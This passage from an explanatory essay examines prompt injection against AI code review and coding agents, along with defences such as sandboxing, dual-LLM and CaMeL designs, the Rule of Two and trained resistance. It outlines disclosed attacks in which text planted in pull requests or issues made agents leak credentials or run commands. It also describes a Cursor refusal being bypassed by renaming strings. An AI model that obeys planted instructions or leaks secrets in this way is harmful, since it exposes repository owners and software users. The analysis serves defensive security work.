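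A careful customer would have found something wrong with PR-Agent in each of the first four rows and could have corrected the first two in a few minutes. CodeRabbit had the flaw that exposed the most repositories, but it would have done much better on the check. Its write access was a reason for caution, but it had a security contact, and if asked about isolation it could truthfully have said that it used sandboxes. The check is good at finding neglected projects and careless settings, but it would not have found the RuboCop flaw. Customers could not see which tools ran inside the sandbox, and Amiet found out by breaking in.

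Customers also cannot see where a vendor keeps its keys. curuinor said CodeRabbit now stores its GitHub key in a vault, but a reader replied on Hacker News that this helps little if the company then copies the key into the environment of the program that runs customers' code. The design that Gill and colleagues published the next month would prevent this, but customers have to take their word for it. Qodo's customers could not have known during the summer of 2025 that a stolen administrator key still worked.

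Past break-ins are the hardest to check, because an intruder with the key to CodeRabbit's app would have made requests under the app's name, and these are difficult to tell from the requests made in ordinary reviews. CodeRabbit said its investigation found "no evidence" that anyone had accessed customer data, but it has not published how it investigated. Forum readers asked how the company could rule out an earlier theft of the key, though no sign of one has emerged.

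Customers can limit their losses even if they can't inspect the vendor's systems. The CodeRabbit key gave access only to the repositories that customers had connected, so a company that had connected two minor projects would have exposed only those two. For repositories that need the tool, a commenter on Hacker News suggested GitHub's rulesets, which can forbid direct changes to chosen branches. A thief with the app's key could then still read the code, but would find it harder to add malware to the version that the project releases.

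## The argument within the debate over prompt injection

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit the damage after an attack succeeds. They would matter less if vendors could prevent prompt injection. Hamiel (2023) argued in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* that nobody could prevent it, more than a year before Amiet first reported flaws in PR-Agent.

### Refrain, Restrict, Trap

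Hamiel's reason is that an application sends the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new text with each request, and the model processes them all together. Developers can label the parts or put marks around outsiders' text, but the labels and marks are also input, and attackers can get around them. Hamiel compared such measures to begging an application not to do something. In his example, a program asked a model whether texts contained the word "attack", and an instruction planted in one of them changed the correct answer, "True", to "False".

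Web programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. They solved it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so Hamiel concluded that prompt injection has no complete fix.

Hamiel proposed a scheme called Refrain, Restrict, Trap to reduce the harm from prompt injection. Refraining means avoiding language models where a failure would do too much harm, and elsewhere using them only for the steps that need them. Restricting means limiting the model's permissions, the untrusted data it takes in, and how much it does without a person involved. Trapping means applying rules to the model's input and output, such as a maximum length. He noted that only refraining removes the risk entirely. He called trapping "incredibly hard to get right",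 and harder still around something as unpredictable as a language model.

Amiet added in 2026 that knowing about prompt injection "isn't enough". The ranking of isolation above model-level defences is inferred from this remark, Hamiel's scheme and the fixes Amiet proposed. Both men also suggest a guardrail filter, so they see some value in model-level defences.

### Assuming that injection succeeds

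Other researchers have stated the ranking more directly. At Black Hat in 2025, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia told developers to assume prompt injection, SC Media reported. Harang said they should design the system as if the model is vulnerable and will "do dumb things". He also warned that an attacker can use anything the model can see, and that nobody should trust the model's output once untrusted text has reached it.

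This last rule is demanding because a code review tool reads strangers' text at the start of nearly every job, which makes all its output suspect. A vendor that followed the rule would not have let GitLab run commands from PR-Agent's answers.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, distinguished soft boundaries from hard ones at the same conference. Guardrails are soft because an attacker can rephrase a request until it gets through. His colleague Marina Simakov demonstrated this on Cursor, which refused to search a repository for secret keys but found them when she gave the same strings a harmless name. A hard boundary, such as denying the agent access to the keys, holds regardless of how the request is worded or how the model responds.

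Zenity had also found a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft blocked the specific prompts the researchers had used, but Bargury thought the same instructions would still work if reworded. Qodo's denylist had the same weakness, though there are far more ways to phrase a request in English than to write a setting in Dynaconf.

### Redesigning the agent

A hard boundary around a whole agent doesn't limit what the agent is permitted to do inside it. Some researchers therefore try to arrange the agent's parts so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues described six such arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The safest they could suggest for coding agents was the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged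 model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a user wants to email a report to an address in a stranger's document. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the address. Ordinary software stores the address and gives the privileged model only a label for it. The privileged model then issues a command to email the report to that label, and the software fills in the address when it sends the email. An instruction planted in the document never reaches the privileged model, which controls the tools, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the report could go to the attacker.

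In a coding agent, the quarantined model would turn other people's code into a strictly formatted description of its functions, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. The privileged model would see no comments, explanations or examples. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agent less useful. The loss could be large, since programmers learn much of what they know about a library from such examples.

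The pattern suits code review better than code writing. A review tool has to read all the untrusted code, but the only action it needs to take is posting a comment. A quarantined model could write the review, and ordinary software could post it after removing anything the code host would run as a command. An attacker could still influence the review, but could not use the tool's other permissions.

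Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea further in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes a short program based on the user's request alone. A special interpreter runs the program, recording where each value came from and checking a policy before each action. In the email example, a policy could forbid sending a private report to an address that came from a stranger's document. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That drop is modest, but somebody has to write the policies. The tasks also didn't include programming, in which an agent often can't plan its work until it has read the code.

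Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, is simpler to apply. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. CodeRabbit's app had all three, since it read strangers' pull requests, had access to private repositories and could write code. A tool for public projects could follow the rule by holding no secrets and having no access to private code. One for private projects could review only changes by trusted employees. Any other tool would need a person's approval before it acted, which would remove much of the reason for automating the review.

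Hamiel reached a similar conclusion at Black Hat. He called generative AI "over-scoped" because the same model answers questions about Shakespeare and helps write code. He wanted specialised systems instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications.

### Training models to resist

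AI laboratories also try to make the model itself resistant by training it to ignore planted instructions and adding filters that look for attacks. Their results in 2026 are much better than one would expect from Hamiel's 2023 post.

The evidence comes mainly from system cards, the documents in which laboratories describe their tests of new models. Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May. Anthropic named coding as one of the areas with the largest gains. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cited a 0.41% success rate on coding tasks for attackers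 who adapted their methods, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

Filters add further protection. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". In a longer version of the quotation, in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny said that layers of defence around the model reduce the attack success rate to about zero.

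These defences have an advantage over containment. A sandbox must leave the agent the permissions it needs for its work, but a model that ignores a planted instruction won't use them for the attacker. Customers also benefit without configuring anything, which matters because few of them configure their tools well.

The success rates depend heavily on the setting, though. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attackers' success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly in a chat, but did worse when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A stranger's pull request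 reaches a code review tool as outside content.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one attack on a task is likely to resist similar ones, and a maintainer may notice the failures. But a stranger can open pull requests on many projects at once with almost no effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

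A near-zero success rate for prompt injection attacks may be acceptable for a small project that holds few secrets, but not for a vendor whose key gives access to thousands of customer repositories, because a single successful attack could expose all of them.

### Misuse of permissions inside the sandbox

Containment has a serious weakness of its own. An agent that fixes bugs has to write code, install packages and propose changes, and an attacker who controls it can misuse those permissions without leaving the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hijacked agent that writes code importing a malicious package. The agent never downloads the package itself, but the attacker hopes the developer will, perhaps outside the sandbox, when the program fails to compile.

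Research in 2026 showed how much harm an attacker can do with the permissions that vendors grant to agents in GitHub workflows. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three agents using text in pull requests and issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan named the method "Comment and Control". Each agent leaked credentials to the researchers through GitHub.

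Guan blamed the architecture, which gave the agents powerful tools and secret keys in the same environment where they processed strangers' text. A filter can't simply remove the injected text because, in his words, "it is context that the agent is designed to process". GitHub had put three further protections around Copilot, including a network firewall, and the researchers bypassed all three. The case is therefore evidence against relying on weak containment as well as against trusting the model.

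All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and blocked its agent from using one tool. Guan thought Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs, and said the attack would still work in principle with some changes. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions but didn't change the agent's tools. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three had issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier, so a team that had pinned an old version might never learn it was vulnerable.

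In August 2026, the security company Novee presented a broader set of attacks at Black Hat. Underhill (2026) reported in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee's researchers had compromised the three companies' coding agents in the companies' own repositories, with the default settings. A single malicious GitHub issue was enough to start an attack. Against Claude Code, the attack led to remote code execution and credential theft. Google gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could leave instructions in a file that later stages of the workflow would read and follow.

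Novee traced these flaws to the software around the models, which controls their tools, permissions and memory. That supports Hamiel and Amiet's claim about ordinary security. A defender of model-level measures could reply that the agents used older models. Guan reported his first finding to Anthropic in October 2025, nine months before Opus 5 was released. Novee's work probably began before that release too, since Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure. A newer model might have refused some of the planted instructions, but it would still have had access to the same keys.

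### Controls that still help

Separating the work into stages addresses much of what Guan and Novee found. One stage reads the text from strangers without access to secrets or powerful tools, and a later stage acts on a checked result. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now describes the instruction file as untrusted input. Underhill adds that the stages must not share a folder that the agent can write to, because the first stage could then pass the attacker's instructions to the next.

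Customers and vendors can also withhold tools from an agent. An agent that reviews code for security has to read the code but has little need to run arbitrary commands. A proxy like the one CodeRabbit's Pai described would keep the real credentials away from the agent.

A coding agent that must write code is harder to secure. The best remaining control is to let it propose changes and have a person decide whether to merge them, but this control is imperfect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and a single malicious import is easy to miss in a long change. In the Copilot attack, a person had to assign the issue to the agent before it would act, but the attacker's instructions were invisible on the page.

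Letting the agent decide what is safe to run is worse. The researchers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* argue that attackers then need only convince the agent. A more promising idea is to reduce an agent's permissions as it works. SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are* quoted a speaker named Hanson on a system that allowed an agent to delete data. He said the agent's actions should have "progressively degraded trust", but it gained power instead. This idea is close to Harang's rule about tainted input, and a workflow could apply it by revoking the agent's write token as soon as it opens a stranger's issue. If the agent had to read the issue to fix it, a person would then need to submit the fix.

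### The case for abstaining

Shortly after Black Hat 2025, Hamiel and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, wrote in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* that the best defence would be not to use coding agents at all. They argued that attackers can get text into an agent in too many ways for patches to stop them all, and that developers in a hurry will grant too much access and approve changes they haven't read. They endorsed Nvidia's advice to limit agents' autonomy and access, and to turn off the Cursor setting that runs commands without asking. But they compared such advice to telling people in a rich neighbourhood to lock their doors, which may not keep out determined thieves if the goods are valuable enough.

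Marcus and Hamiel also conceded the main argument for coding agents, which is that they can "save massive amounts of time" by choosing frameworks, installing packages, fixing bugs and writing whole programs. They doubted that many developers would give this up, and said only that the arguments for abstinence deserve consideration. Much of the benefit depends on the same access that creates the danger, as The Next Web pointed out, so a team can't remove all the risk without losing some of the usefulness.

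Hamiel's advice in 2023 was more practical because it applied to one function at a time. He told developers to ask what harm a failure would do and what the model offers that other methods don't. By that test, a team should probably refuse to let issues filed by strangers start an agent that holds release credentials, since the agent saves the team some sorting but puts every user of the software at risk. The team could reasonably let a developer use an agent on the company's own code, in a sandbox without production keys. But downloaded packages and documentation still contain text from outsiders, so the developer has to read what the agent wrote.

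Giving up coding agents would also not remove all of the danger. A team that gave them up but kept using CodeRabbit for its reviews would still have been exposed in January 2025, because Amiet's attack on the service needed no prompt injection.
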